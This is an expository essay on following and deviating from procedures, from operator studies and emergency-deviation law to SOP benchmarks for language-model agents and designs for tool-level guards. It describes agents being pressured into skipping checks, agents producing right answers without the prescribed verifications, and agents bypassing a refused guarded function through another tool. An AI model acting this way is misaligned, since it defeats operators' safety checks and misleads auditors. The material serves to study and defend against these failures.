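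Schauer holds that a rule binds only if people follow it even where it gives the wrong result. An operator who speeds up the pump as the SOP directs, but only after deciding that the tank needs more chlorine, is using the SOP as a rule of thumb. DeCew's *Book Review* (1994) of Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* discusses a park that bans vehicles to preserve peace and quiet. A vehicle mounted as a war memorial makes no noise, but on Schauer's account the ban is still a reason to keep it out.

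Schauer gives two main reasons for accepting such results. One is that people allowed to set a rule aside will sometimes do so wrongly. If following the rule leads to six mistakes in a thousand cases and individual judgement leads to ten, the rule is better, even if each of the six looks foolish. The other reason is about who should have the authority to make exceptions. A police officer may have good grounds to tap a suspect's phone without the court order the law requires, but Schauer and many others would not want the officer to make that decision. Similarly, the owner of an SOP may refuse to let a controller depart from it, however good the controller's record is.

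A rule can bind without being absolute. Schauer thinks American law mostly treats rules as presumptions, which judges follow unless they have "a reason of great strength" not to. Judges look briefly for anything that stands out, rather than reopening the whole question in every case. Similarly, a program could follow the SOP unless a check, run every minute, shows that the reading has not responded to the last change in dose. If breaking the SOP instead carries a penalty in the reward, the controller trades the rule off against everything else at every step.

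### How operators treat procedures

In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Dekker (2003) contrasts two views of procedures. On the first view, a procedure is the safest known way to do a job, following it takes only simple if–then reasoning, and safety results from compliance. On the second, no procedure can specify every situation it applies to, so safety depends on people's skill in judging when and how to adapt it. In *Working to rule, or working safely*, Hale and Borys (2013) find the same division in their review of research since 1986 on workplace safety rules. They draw on both views to propose a system of rule management based on monitoring and adapting the rules.

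Supporters of strict compliance can cite a 1987 study for an aircraft manufacturer, which identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker objects that such studies select cases by outcome, and that flights that end safely may contain just as many deviations. But his own examples have the same weakness. In the Mann Gulch fire of 1949, the firefighters who died were those who obeyed the instruction to carry their tools everywhere. This case shows that following a procedure can lead to deaths, but not how often that happens.

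The Government of Alberta's *When good workers ignore the rules* cites research by Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (2010), who observed workers intentionally deviating from procedures in nearly half of day-to-day operations, even in the most reliable organisations. Workers who deviated on purpose were also two to three times more likely to make unintentional errors. Deviating may not cause those errors, since a badly written procedure or a rushed shift could cause both.

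*Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 1998) lists the main reasons workers break rules: they expect to have to bend them to get the job done, feel experienced enough to manage without them, see a short cut, or have to improvise because nobody planned the work properly. The Human Diver's *Violations are common...So don't be surprised when people break rules* quotes Hudson and colleagues' finding that only 22.5 percent of people could reasonably be relied on not to have bent the rules and not to do so in future. Because the figure counts people, and the other 77.5 percent include those who might only bend a rule later, it does not measure how often people break rules.

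Aircraft maintenance shows how the gap between written and actual work arises. Mechanics may have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with several faults, far from base and without the right part. According to Dekker, their supervisors take a signature to mean that the mechanics followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite the shortages. The mechanics teach each other the methods that work and keep unofficial notes.

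The gap between procedure and practice can also grow over time. Dekker describes how a rule written for the worst case seems excessive on most days. Someone departs from it slightly and nothing goes wrong. That departure becomes normal practice, and the next one starts from there. After a few years, people inside the organisation no longer see what they do as a violation.

### Unexplained deviations in plant logs

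A plant's logs therefore contain a mixture of actions that followed the written rules, sensible workarounds, shortcuts and mistakes. They usually include the command but not the reason for it. Suppose the chlorine analyser reads low for ten minutes after each cleaning, and the operators have learned to leave the pump alone during that time. If nobody logs the cleaning, the data show only that the residual falls below 0.10 about once a week and the operator does nothing.

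A controller trained to imitate these logs might learn to ignore some low readings, but it could not learn which ones, because the data doesn't include the cleaning. If the engineers delete every entry that breaks the SOP and train on the rest, the controller will raise the dose after every cleaning. The engineers would do better to ask the operators about those entries. Once the engineers know about the cleaning, they can add a signal for it so the controller can tell a freshly cleaned analyser from a real chlorine shortage.

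Unwritten adaptations can also disappear when somebody changes a procedure. *A very temporary operating instruction*, a case study from British air traffic control, examines a temporary instruction meant to prevent aircraft from unintentionally leaving their assigned flight levels. The change had unexpected effects, and the researchers found that normal work already included adaptations that made it safer. Replacing operators with an automated controller is a much larger change than a temporary instruction, so engineers should watch the work as well as read the manual before automating the job.

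### Swissair 111

On 2 September 1998, a Swissair MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva crashed into the sea off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. The pilots had smelled something odd in the cockpit, seen a little smoke and turned towards Halifax. Dekker, relying on a January 1999 Wall Street Journal article, reports that the co-pilot suggested descending rapidly and dumping fuel early, but the captain told him not to descend too fast and insisted on going through the checklists for smoke and fire.

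Dekker uses the crash to illustrate a double bind. People blame a crew for being inflexible if it follows the procedure when the situation calls for something else, but they also blame a crew that departs from the procedure on incomplete information and fails. More pressure to comply reduces failed adaptations, but it also makes crews wait for more evidence before they adapt, and they may not have time.

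The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* weakens this example. The pilots did not know that a fire was spreading above the ceiling, and the board considered their preparations for landing consistent with not knowing. Dropping the checklist when they made their urgency call, 17 minutes before the crash, would not have saved the aircraft. The board calculated a theoretical descent from that point and concluded that they could not have landed safely.

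The procedures were still inadequate. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces a finding that the MD-11's smoke checklist could take 20 to 30 minutes to complete, but the aircraft hit the water about 20 minutes after the first smell. The crew also had no procedure for finding and eliminating the source of the smoke. Following the procedures perfectly could not have made up for either fault. An engineer who encodes an emergency procedure should therefore record how long it takes and compare that with how fast the hazard can develop.

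### Legal permission to deviate

Some laws allow people to break rules in an emergency. In the United States, the eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot in command the final authority on operating the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, paragraph (b) lets the pilot deviate from any rule in that part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires. The regulator can ask for a report afterwards. A pilot who deviates from an air traffic control clearance must also notify the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

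AOPA's *When Is It An Emergency*, a legal column from the US aircraft owners' association, adds that pilots lose this freedom if they created the emergency themselves. Controllers need the same restriction. If the controller that had used up its pump starts before the cloudburst could then exceed the limit without losing reward, training would favour policies that run out of starts.

Nuclear plants face stricter conditions. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant may depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications in an emergency. The eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* repeats the permission for plants licensed under a newer part of the regulations, and sets these conditions:

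- The action is reasonable, and the plant needs it immediately to protect public health and safety.
- No action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.
- A qualified person approves the departure before anyone carries it out.

The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that 50.54(y) requires approval by at least a licensed senior operator at existing plants. At some newer plants, a "generally licensed reactor operator" may approve.

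These texts rely on a person who can recognise an emergency, judge what is reasonable, explain the decision later and lose a licence over it. This is true even when the person is not in the vehicle. For small drones, the eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives the permission to the "remote pilot in command". An automated controller in a nuclear plant could recommend a departure from procedure, but a qualified person would have to approve it. None of these provisions covers a sewage works, whose permit has its own, narrower emergency provisions.

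The newer nuclear rules allow a reactor to vary its output with grid demand if an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system can immediately refuse demands that could threaten safe operation. Software may therefore refuse an instruction in order to protect the plant, but it may not decide alone to go outside the licence. This distinction works well when refusing is the safer choice, but it helps less with the chlorine pump, where both raising the dose and refusing to raise it can harm the river.

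### Judging exceptions less reliably than the rule

The argument that a controller should never deviate from procedure assumes that its judgment about exceptions is less reliable than following the rule, that nobody can review its deviations in time, and that it can hand over to a person instead.

Whether following the SOP is more reliable depends on error rates that a plant can try to measure. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 low chlorine readings come from a faulty analyser. A controller that always follows the SOP makes 10 mistakes. A second controller, which is allowed to hold the dose when it classifies a reading as false, catches 9 of the 10 faults but misclassifies 2 percent of the 990 genuine readings, making about 21 mistakes in total. If it misclassifies only 0.5 percent of them, it makes about 6, so allowing deviation is more reliable in this case, although the same kind of calculation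 supported following the rule in Schauer's example.

One kind of mistake may also be more serious than the other. If an overdose does five times as much harm as an hour of underdosing, the controller with 21 mistakes causes 25 units of harm, compared with 50 under strict compliance. If underdosing is five times worse, the controller causes about 100 units and strict compliance causes 10. An engineer who compares only error rates could choose the wrong controller.

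The measurement is difficult because exceptions are rare. If a controller catches nine of the ten known faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent. Testing it on invented faults gives more data, but only about faults that somebody thought of.

The reward can make the controller's judgement worse. Chlorine costs money, and the laboratory measures bacteria only once a week, so a policy that treats doubtful readings as false saves chlorine every time and seldom loses reward. Schauer warns of a similar bias in people, who tend to overestimate their own judgement and, when allowed to reconsider their own role, usually decide to give themselves more power. Engineers should therefore train the program's fault detector on confirmed faults and keep it separate from the part that earns the reward.

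The premise is a reasonable starting assumption for a new controller, but it isn't true of controllers in general. Schauer himself denies that the same answer suits every decision-maker and every setting. Even if a controller outperforms the rule on every measure, that rebuts only his argument about error, and the SOP's owner still has to authorize the controller to depart from the procedure.

### Reviewing a deviation in time

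The chlorine controller makes a decision every minute, and a supervisor can't check all 1,440 a day, whether or not they follow the procedure. On the night of the blocked tube, following the procedure causes the damage. Lack of review is a reason to limit the consequences of any single decision, but it isn't by itself a reason to follow the procedure.

By law, a pilot can act first and explain later, but a nuclear plant needs approval beforehand. Review after the event is in one respect easier with an automated controller than with a pilot, because engineers can replay the exact inputs and see what the program would have done with a different reading. However, they can't rely on deterrence, because a controller holds no licence that could be revoked.

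The case for caution is stronger when a company runs the same program at many sites. If it has 40 sites and takes a week to review a deviation, a mistake that arises once a day at each site will happen 280 times before anyone corrects it. Forty human operators would be less likely to all make the same misjudgement. The company can reduce this risk by allowing a new exception at one site first, and by suspending it everywhere after the first unexplained use.

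Much of the review can also happen before the deviation. If the owner has approved a specific exception in advance, the supervisor only has to check afterward whether its conditions were met.

### Handing over to a person

On the night of the blocked tube, the residual passes the legal limit in the ninth minute. If the technician on call needs five minutes to log in and ten to work out that the analyser is faulty, the diagnosis comes too late. The controller also has to decide what to do with the pump during those fifteen minutes. Handing over therefore shortens the time during which the controller must choose between complying and deviating, but doesn't remove the choice.

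An earlier alarm helps only if there is an earlier sign of trouble. In the heaviest rain, with one pump running, the level in the other works' inlet well rises 0.15 metres a minute. To give a person ten minutes before the level reaches 3.0 metres, the controller would have to call at 1.5 metres. The well might pass that level every morning, and staff who get a call every day will stop hurrying.

The person also needs something the controller lacks, such as better information, another tool or more authority. In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) spent three months studying a water utility, where they accompanied six maintenance crews (ten operators in total). The crews often stopped work, usually by handing the job to another crew, and found this easy when it was the best way to get the job done. They considered stopping because of procedures,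 but rarely did. They did not think stopping made the work safer, because if one crew could not comply with a procedure, the next would probably have the same problem. The study covers only a few crews at one organisation, but the reasoning applies to a technician who receives the controller's problem along with the same SOP and no authority to depart from it.

Engineers already use automatic systems, such as the float switch in the inlet well and the collision-avoidance system in aircraft, to override people or other controllers in very short emergencies. A person therefore need not always make the final decision. But engineers and regulators fixed in advance the conditions in which these systems act, so their use doesn't show that a controller should have open-ended discretion.

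### Comply, stop, hand over or use a written exception

The chlorine example allows a direct comparison of the options.

| Option | Result on the night of the blocked tube | Where it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The residual passes 0.31 in the ninth minute | The rule seldom misfires, and the harm is small or reversible |
| Stop dosing | Live bacteria reach the river | The plant has a safe state in which it can wait |
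| Hand over | Help comes after about fifteen minutes | There is time, and the person can do something the controller can't |
| Deviate within a written exception | The dose stays near its normal level until the technician arrives | Someone foresaw the fault, and the sensors can detect it |

Stopping is a popular default because many machines are safe when they are off. But stopping the chlorine pump is unsafe because water keeps flowing through the tank without being dosed. Designers should work out what happens when each piece of equipment stops before they make stopping its default.

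A written exception for the blocked tube could read: "If the speed has risen by 10 points and the reading has not changed within five minutes, return to the average speed for this flow over the past week, call the technician, and hold that speed for at most one hour." It gives a condition the controller can check, an action, a time limit and a person to notify. The plant manager can approve it like any other part of the SOP. Dekker describes a similar approach for pilots, in which an airline can decide in advance which tasks overloaded crews should drop first and train them to do so.

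The exception is a generalisation, so it can give the wrong result too. If the chlorine store runs empty, the pump speeds up, but no chlorine arrives and the reading doesn't change. The controller then returns the pump to its normal speed and reports a faulty analyser while untreated water flows into the river. A flow meter on the chlorine line would distinguish an empty store from a faulty analyser, so the exception should also require a normal chlorine flow. Engineers can look for such gaps by listing every fault that would produce the same readings and checking how the controller would respond to each under the exception.

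When a situation matches no exception, the controller needs a default for the minutes before a person responds, and the owner should choose that default separately for each rule. For the chlorine pump, a sensible default is to follow the SOP only up to a speed that has never taken the residual above the permit limit at the present flow, then hold that speed and call for help. The controller doesn't fully comply with the SOP, but on the night of the blocked tube the technician has time to arrive before the river receives an illegal dose.

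## Language-model agents that read procedures as text

The exception for the blocked tube is a few lines of ordinary English, but an engineer has to turn it into code before a controller can use it. A language-model agent can use the English text directly. Such an agent is a large language model that acts by calling software tools. The model writes the name of a function and its inputs, and a program runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. A company can paste its SOP into the agent's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and give the agent the functions that an employee would use.

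Suppose the wastewater works puts the rule "open the discharge valve and confirm it before starting the pump" in the agent's prompt. The agent has three tools, which open the valve, read its position switch and start the pump. Nobody has to write a formula, and when the manual changes, somebody pastes in the new text. But the agent can still start the pump without reading the switch. The instruction makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, as a mask would by making the command unavailable.

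Written rules also remain vague when an agent reads them as text. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a patient registration procedure at a Texas university. Two of its steps tell staff to verify the patient's insurance, but neither explains how, and it isn't clear why there are two. Someone encoding the procedure would have had to ask what the steps meant. An agent interprets them anew on each run, perhaps differently for the next patient, and nobody reviews its interpretation.

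### The same rules as text and as code

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents follow such text by expressing each rule in both English and code. The agent receives the English version and is free to break the rules. A program with the same tools uses the code version to work out what a compliant agent would have done. The team later renamed the benchmark *SOPBench* (2025).

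The agents serve customers of simulated organisations, including a bank, a library and a motor-vehicle office. Each request needs one main action, such as booking a driving test, and the rules set conditions for it. The conditions come in four forms. The examples below are from the motor-vehicle office, and the errors are invented.

| Form | Example | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Renew a vehicle only if it has valid insurance | Taking the customer's word for the insurance |
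| And | Book a driving test only if the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test | Checking the age and then booking |
| Or | Accept either the account password or the social security number as identification | Demanding both |
| Chain | Before renewing insurance, verify that the customer has a registered vehicle, then that the vehicle is currently insured | Checking in the reverse order |

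Rules can nest, and a check can have conditions of its own, such as logging the customer in first.

An agent passes a case only if it meets three requirements:

- It never carried out an action whose conditions were not met.
- The database ends up in the same state as under the program.
- It made the required checks before acting.

The last requirement is meant to catch guessing. The team generated cases by varying which conditions hold. When three conditions are joined by "and", the agent may act in only one of the eight combinations, so refusal is often the right answer. In a set of 125 bank cases that other researchers later used, refusal was right in 86, so an agent that refused every customer without looking anything up would have made the right decision 69 percent of the time.

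In the first version, the models made few mistakes in the tool calls themselves. Their most common failure was skipping a required check or making it in the wrong order, and the second most common was misjudging whether the action was allowed. Most models also did worse when the prompt contained the rules and tools for the whole organisation instead of only those relevant to the request. A company that pastes its manual into the prompt creates the same problem.

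The benchmark's scores are now out of date. GPT-4o passed 69 percent of the original 663 cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49 percent. The second version has seven organisations, 167 tools and more than 900 cases. Of the 18 models tested on it, those trained to reason at length, such as o4-mini-high, did best, while several other strong models passed only 30 to 50 percent.

### Customers who ask the agent to skip a check

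In another test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play a customer who keeps pressing for an action that the rules forbid. On the healthcare cases, GPT-4o's pass rate as an agent fell from 82 to 53 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 51 to 26, and GPT-4o-mini's from 28 to 17. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 82 cases, fewer than the 130 in that domain, and all three models date from 2024, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents.

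Newer models share the cause of this weakness, though, which is that the rules and the customer's messages both reach the model as text. A customer who writes "your manager has already approved this" adds a sentence that conflicts with the SOP, and the model has to decide which one to act on. Training can make it favour the SOP much more often. The program that holds the same rules as code doesn't have to make this choice, because it checks the database for the approval and doesn't read the message.

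### Thirteen procedures from Amazon

Nandi and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, tested agents on longer procedures. Industry experts wrote 13 SOPs for jobs such as classifying dangerous goods, registering patients and inspecting aircraft. A language model refined the text and generated the tools and data, which people then checked. The 2026 version has 2,411 tasks. In each, an agent receives the SOP and one case, calls tools that return prepared answers, and gives a final decision.

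The researchers tested two agent designs. In the simpler one, the model calls tools in a loop until it has an answer. In the other, called ReAct, it writes down its reasoning before each call. Claude 4 Opus completed 45 percent of the aircraft inspections correctly with the simple design and 97 percent with ReAct. On business verification, it did better with the simple design, scoring 43 percent compared with 31 percent for ReAct. A model's score therefore means little unless the agent design is reported with it.

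With ReAct, Claude 4 Opus averaged 72.4 percent and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 63.3. Nandi and colleagues conclude that a newer model can be worse and that companies should test before upgrading. Their comparison is between different product lines, and Opus is the larger model. Within each line the drop is smaller, from 68.7 to 63.3 percent for Sonnet and from 72.4 to 68.3 for Opus. With the simple design, the two Sonnets scored almost the same, at 67.8 and 67.5 percent. The newer models may just be less suited to this version of ReAct. The advice holds either way, because changing the model can change how an agent behaves even when the SOP and tools stay the same.

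Procedures are difficult partly because of their shape. The 2025 version of *SOP-Maze*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, sorts 397 test cases from 23 business scenarios into two types. Wide procedures require the model to choose among many alternatives, while deep ones consist of long chains in which each step depends on the ones before. In Amazon's results, branching alone did not make the agents fail. They averaged 84 percent on a fraud procedure with 12 decision points, but only 28 percent on a video annotation procedure with two. The video procedure is longer, however, and comes with 26 tools, 20 of which are distractions. When the researchers removed those 20, one agent's success rose from 21 to 37 percent. Giving an agent fewer tools takes little effort, and it also reduces the number of things the agent can do wrong.

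Models from 2026 score higher on benchmarks of business tasks, but their scores are not close to perfect. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 passed 459 of 555 tasks (83 percent), GPT-5.6 Sol passed 451, and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 464 at about a twelfth of the cost of Opus 5. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of single attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored lower than the older GPT-5.4 (58.3 percent against 65.4), which supports Amazon's warning about upgrades. Both benchmarks measure success at whole tasks, and an agent can complete a task without following the procedure for it.

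### Right answers without the checks

Suppose the discharge valve at the works opens properly 99 times in 100. An agent that opens the valve and starts the pump without reading the switch has a task success rate of 99 percent and an adherence rate of zero. The plant wrote the rule for the one run in 100 when the valve doesn't open properly.

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) tested four models, from the small Ministral 3 8B to the much stronger Kimi K2.5, on 13 procedures from Amazon's benchmark, with the whole SOP in the system prompt. On the procedure for verifying businesses, between 31 and 49 percent of each model's correct answers came from runs in which, according to the paper, the agent had used none of the prescribed verification tools. The figure for Kimi K2.5 was 48 percent, so using a stronger model did not solve the problem.

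That procedure was an extreme case. Across all the procedures Schabert and Peters analysed, correct answers without the prescribed process made up 2.1 to 4.5 percent of runs. But their test of adherence is lenient, because an agent passes by calling at least half of the expected tools, in any order and with any inputs. An agent at the works that opened the valve, skipped the switch and started the pump would pass, having used two of the three tools. So would one that started the pump before opening the valve. They chose the threshold because agents can legitimately skip tools in procedures that branch. A plant that knows which check matters should measure separately whether agents perform it.

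They also found a fault that affects Amazon's scores. In the procedure for inspecting warehouse packages, a tool that compares barcodes returns a result based on whether the order number is odd or even, so an agent that follows the procedure faithfully gets 41 percent of cases wrong and can score at most 59 percent. The best agent in Amazon's own results scored 69 percent. If the fault was already present then, that agent must have been marked right on at least 10 percent of all tasks despite the procedure leading to the wrong answer on them. A benchmark that grades only the final answer can't distinguish an agent like this from a more careful one.

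### Rewriting the text

Better-written SOPs are part of the remedy. Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures with the keywords of RFC 2119, a 1997 document that fixes the meaning of "must", "should" and "may" in internet standards, much as the drafting directives do for industrial standards. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61 to 83 percent. The keywords alone had almost no effect in earlier trials. The useful changes were naming the exact tool for each step, giving numerical thresholds, and spelling out the unusual cases, details that an encoder would also have to supply.

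Clarifying the text also raised the share of correct answers reached without following the process from 0.3 to 5.1 percent, because the model could now infer the result from the rules and the case data without calling the tools. For example, if the SOP gives the threshold for a dangerous goods label and the request already contains a plausible figure, the model can compare that figure with the threshold instead of recalculating it.

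Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, turned the rules of SOPBench into something like a computer program for the model to read. Each customer request has a main routine, and each rule has a subroutine that gives the condition, the tool for checking it, and an instruction to return a verdict with the tool's result quoted as evidence. If a required condition fails, the routine ends in a refusal before it reaches the action.

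They compared three arrangements on the 125 bank cases: the benchmark's ordinary English rules, the full text of the program, and only the routine the model is working on. The third cuts the instructions in view from about 10,000 characters to about 570. The table gives the percentage of cases passed.

| Model | English rules | Full program text | One routine at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
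| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 68.8 | 54.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 75.2 | 48.8 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved almost entirely on cases that called for a refusal, where its score rose from 69 to 93 and then to 100 percent. On cases where it should act, it stayed between 72 and 77 percent. So the program text mainly stopped it from mishandling requests it had to refuse. A perfect score on 86 refusals is still consistent with a true success rate as low as about 96 percent. Yu and colleagues also excluded nine cases that no agent had ever passed, at least some of them because of simulator faults. If those nine count as failures, the three overall scores become 65.7, 80.6 and 86.6 percent.

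Across all seven organisations, both of the stronger models did better with one routine at a time than with the full program text. The two weaker models did much worse this way on the bank cases. GPT-4o-mini often kept checking after it had completed the action, which breaks the benchmark's required sequence even when it does no harm. When Yu and colleagues counted the harmless cases as passes, its score was still 11 points below its result with the full text.

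### Releasing one step at a time

Schabert and Peters also tried showing the model one step at a time. A server holds the SOP and releases a step, the agent carries it out and reports the result, and the server then releases the next. Correct answers reached without following the process fell to 0.2 or 0.3 percent of runs for every model. On the procedure for verifying businesses, the share of correct answers reached this way fell from between 31 and 49 percent to between 0 and 8 percent. The reports also form a step-by-step log of each run that an auditor can read.

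Stepwise delivery lowered task success by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points for the three stronger models, because an agent that can't see the later steps can't plan for them or notice a mistake in the current one. The gain in adherence also depends on the lenient threshold. If an agent has to call every expected tool, adherence falls under stepwise delivery for two of the models, from 87 to 84 percent for GLM 5 and from 89 to 83 percent for Kimi K2.5. The comparison may also favour the stepwise version, because the researchers used its logs to correct errors in the SOPs and had no equivalent source of corrections for the other version.

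The two studies found opposite results for weak models. Ministral 3 8B gained 6.5 points of success backed by the procedure when it received one step at a time, while Yu's weaker models lost 14 to 26 points when they saw one routine at a time. In Yu's design the model has to move between routines itself, whereas Schabert and Peters's server decides what comes next. That difference may not fully explain the results, because when Yu and colleagues still made the model move between routines but left the full text in view, the loss was too small to be statistically significant. The models and benchmarks also differed. A company that wants to use a small, cheap model should therefore test both arrangements on its own procedures.

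Both methods also need someone to prepare the procedure. Yu's program came from rules the benchmark already held in machine-readable form, and it was not tested on a plain manual. Schabert and Peters had to correct tool names and branching logic in four of the procedures. People must therefore still do much of the translation work that the agent seemed to make unnecessary, though the result is still text a supervisor can read.

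### Permissions on the tool calls

Neither arrangement blocks anything. Schabert and Peters's server moves on when the model *reports* that it has completed a step. Yu and colleagues' program logs a skipped check but lets the action go ahead. They chose not to block the action because customers change their minds, evidence can arrive in several valid orders, and an agent may not be able to recover from a wrongly blocked action. They add that irreversible actions still need a hard guard in the tools.

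Such a guard is a safety filter for software. At the works, the function that starts the pump would read the valve's position switch and count the starts in the past hour. If the valve was shut or the pump had already started six times, the function would return the reason without starting the pump. The agent would still read the manual to decide whether a start makes sense, which pump to use and what to tell the operator. An operator might persuade the agent that the valve is open, but the function would not start the pump while the switch showed the valve shut.

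The answer to Yu's objection is to guard the final action and let the agent choose how to reach it. The function can ignore whether the agent checked the valve before or after reading the well level. For a bank transfer, the guard would check that the customer has identified themselves and that the balance is sufficient, and would accept any order of checks that establishes both. It also has to reproduce the "or" rules correctly. A guard that required both the password and the social security number would turn away honest customers, however well the agent reasoned.

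The guard has to check the facts independently of the agent. Suppose the function for starting the pump has an input called "valve confirmed", which the agent sets to true or false. An agent that has skipped the check can still set it to true, and a guard that tests only this input would let the pump start. Yu's requirement to quote the tool's result is a partial defence, since an auditor can compare the quotation with the log, but only after the pump has started.

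Every other way to produce the same effect needs the guard too. If the agent has a general tool for writing values to the control system, it can start the pump without calling the guarded function. It may do so without bad intentions, since trying another tool after a refused call is an ordinary way to get a task done. The agent's account should therefore be able to write to the control system only through the guarded functions.

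Designs for factories put a similar layer between model and machine. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Stuttgart, connects agents to equipment through a digital twin, a software representation of the plant that stays synchronised with it. The twin gives the agent the plant's current state as text and a set of functions to call. The equipment acts only if the model's output fits the format of those functions. This limits the agent to known operations, but a correctly formatted command can still be wrong at that moment, so the twin also needs the guard's checks. Xia tested the design in prototypes and case studies. One limitation Xia lists is that humans still need to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

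Evidence from real operations is more limited. Yu and colleagues mention that a company's employees used the researchers' system to complete one industrial workflow with 13 routines and 87 steps. They present this as a sign that the method can transfer, but they give no comparison or error rate.

A company can decide which rules to put in code by considering what happens if the agent gets a step wrong. A supervisor can correct a badly worded reply to a complaint later, so the instruction for writing replies can stay in the text. A payment, a deleted record or a pump started against a closed valve can't be undone, so the conditions for those actions belong in the functions that carry them out. For a step that nobody has managed to encode, such as the return from storm mode, the function can require approval that a supervisor enters in a system the agent can read but not write to.

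## Keeping to a fixed procedure while learning

A controller that keeps learning changes gradually for as long as it runs, whereas an agent gets a new model only when somebody upgrades it. Because the company approved one procedure and tested one version of the controller against it, the company has to know which later changes are allowed and who must agree to them.

### Three things called adaptation

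Suppose the SOP for the chlorine tank allows a residual of at most 0.25 milligrams per litre and pump speeds between 20 and 60 percent. Engineers and vendors use the word "adaptation" for three different changes at such a plant:

- **Learning within the procedure.** The limits stay fixed, and the controller changes its policy while it runs the pump. In March it doses at 42 percent for a certain flow, and by June it has learned that 38 is enough. Its model is adaptive, because the parameters go on changing in use.
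- **Retraining between approvals.** The model is static, so its parameters stay frozen while it runs. Every few months the engineers train a new version on newer data, test it and install it.
- **Changing the procedure.** The limit on the residual moves from 0.25 to 0.28.

Classical adaptive control already learns within a fixed procedure, by adjusting a few parameters in a model whose structure engineers have set. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, credit it with great success, but note that many real systems have no known model to adjust. At the chlorine tank, the only adjustable parameter might be the rise in chlorine residual for each extra percent of pump speed. Staff could require it to stay between 0.003 and 0.005 and test the controller across that range. A neural network that learns by changing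 thousands of weights has no comparably short list of parameters for staff to approve.

### What a well-kept rule leaves out of the data

A plant that follows its SOP closely produces poor data for improving on it. Suppose the SOP prescribes a speed of 40 percent at a certain flow. The log covers 10,000 minutes at that flow, and in 50 of them the operators used 35 percent instead. To estimate how a policy of always using 35 percent would perform, a statistician can weight each record by

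(chance that the new policy takes the action) / (chance that the operators took it)

The weight is 0 for 9,950 of the records and 200 for the other 50, so the estimate rests on less than an hour of data. If the operators had never departed from the SOP, every weight would be 0 and no estimate would be possible. The 50 minutes may also be unrepresentative. If operators turned the pump down only on cold nights, when chlorine decays more slowly, the records make the 35 percent setting look better than it would be on a July afternoon. The cooling plants had the same difficulty with settings that their old controller had hardly varied.

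Somebody therefore has to try a speed of 35 percent, which may break a limit. If that speed causes a breach in one hour out of 100, a trial will probably reveal the problem within 300 hours, but only by causing a breach. Confirming that the speed is safe takes longer, because showing with 95 percent confidence that breaches occur in fewer than one hour in 1,000 requires about 3,000 hours without a breach, or 125 days of continuous running.

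Smaller steps are less dangerous but also less informative. If the residual scatters by 0.02 and rises by 0.00375 for each percentage point of speed, detecting the effect of a five-point step takes about 18 independent readings at each setting. Detecting the effect of a one-point step takes about 450, or 25 times as many, and the plant may change before the learner has collected them.

### Plants that drift

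The position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists four sources of change after a controller goes into service. The controller's own actions can alter what it controls, as when frequent starts wear out a pump. The surroundings can change, for example when a new housing estate adds to the inflow. The goals can change, as when a permit is renewed with a stricter limit. Finally, the controller can encounter something absent from its training data, such as a new chemical released by a factory upstream.

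Neither a frozen controller nor a frozen filter responds to any of this. If wear makes the second pump take a minute longer to start, the shield for the inlet well still allows starts at 2.70 metres, even though the water now peaks at 3.15 metres, above the limit.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) distinguishes two failures. A controller may satisfy a limit that no longer keeps people safe, which updating the filter solves. Updating the filter does not help when someone knows the right new limit but conditions change faster than the controller can adjust to it.

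### Robots that lose a leg

Coursey and colleagues tested how well simulated robots keep to a fixed safety limit when their bodies or tasks change. They trained the robots with up to eight algorithms, with five random starting points for each. A two-legged runner lost its front or back leg and later got it back, with a change every million steps. A four-legged robot lost two legs at a time. Both were rewarded for speed but had fixed speed limits of 3.21 and 2.62 metres per second, respectively. A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, without tipping a coffee mug in the way.

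Some of the algorithms were designed to respect limits and others to remember earlier tasks. A common method for remembering, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the training:

Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

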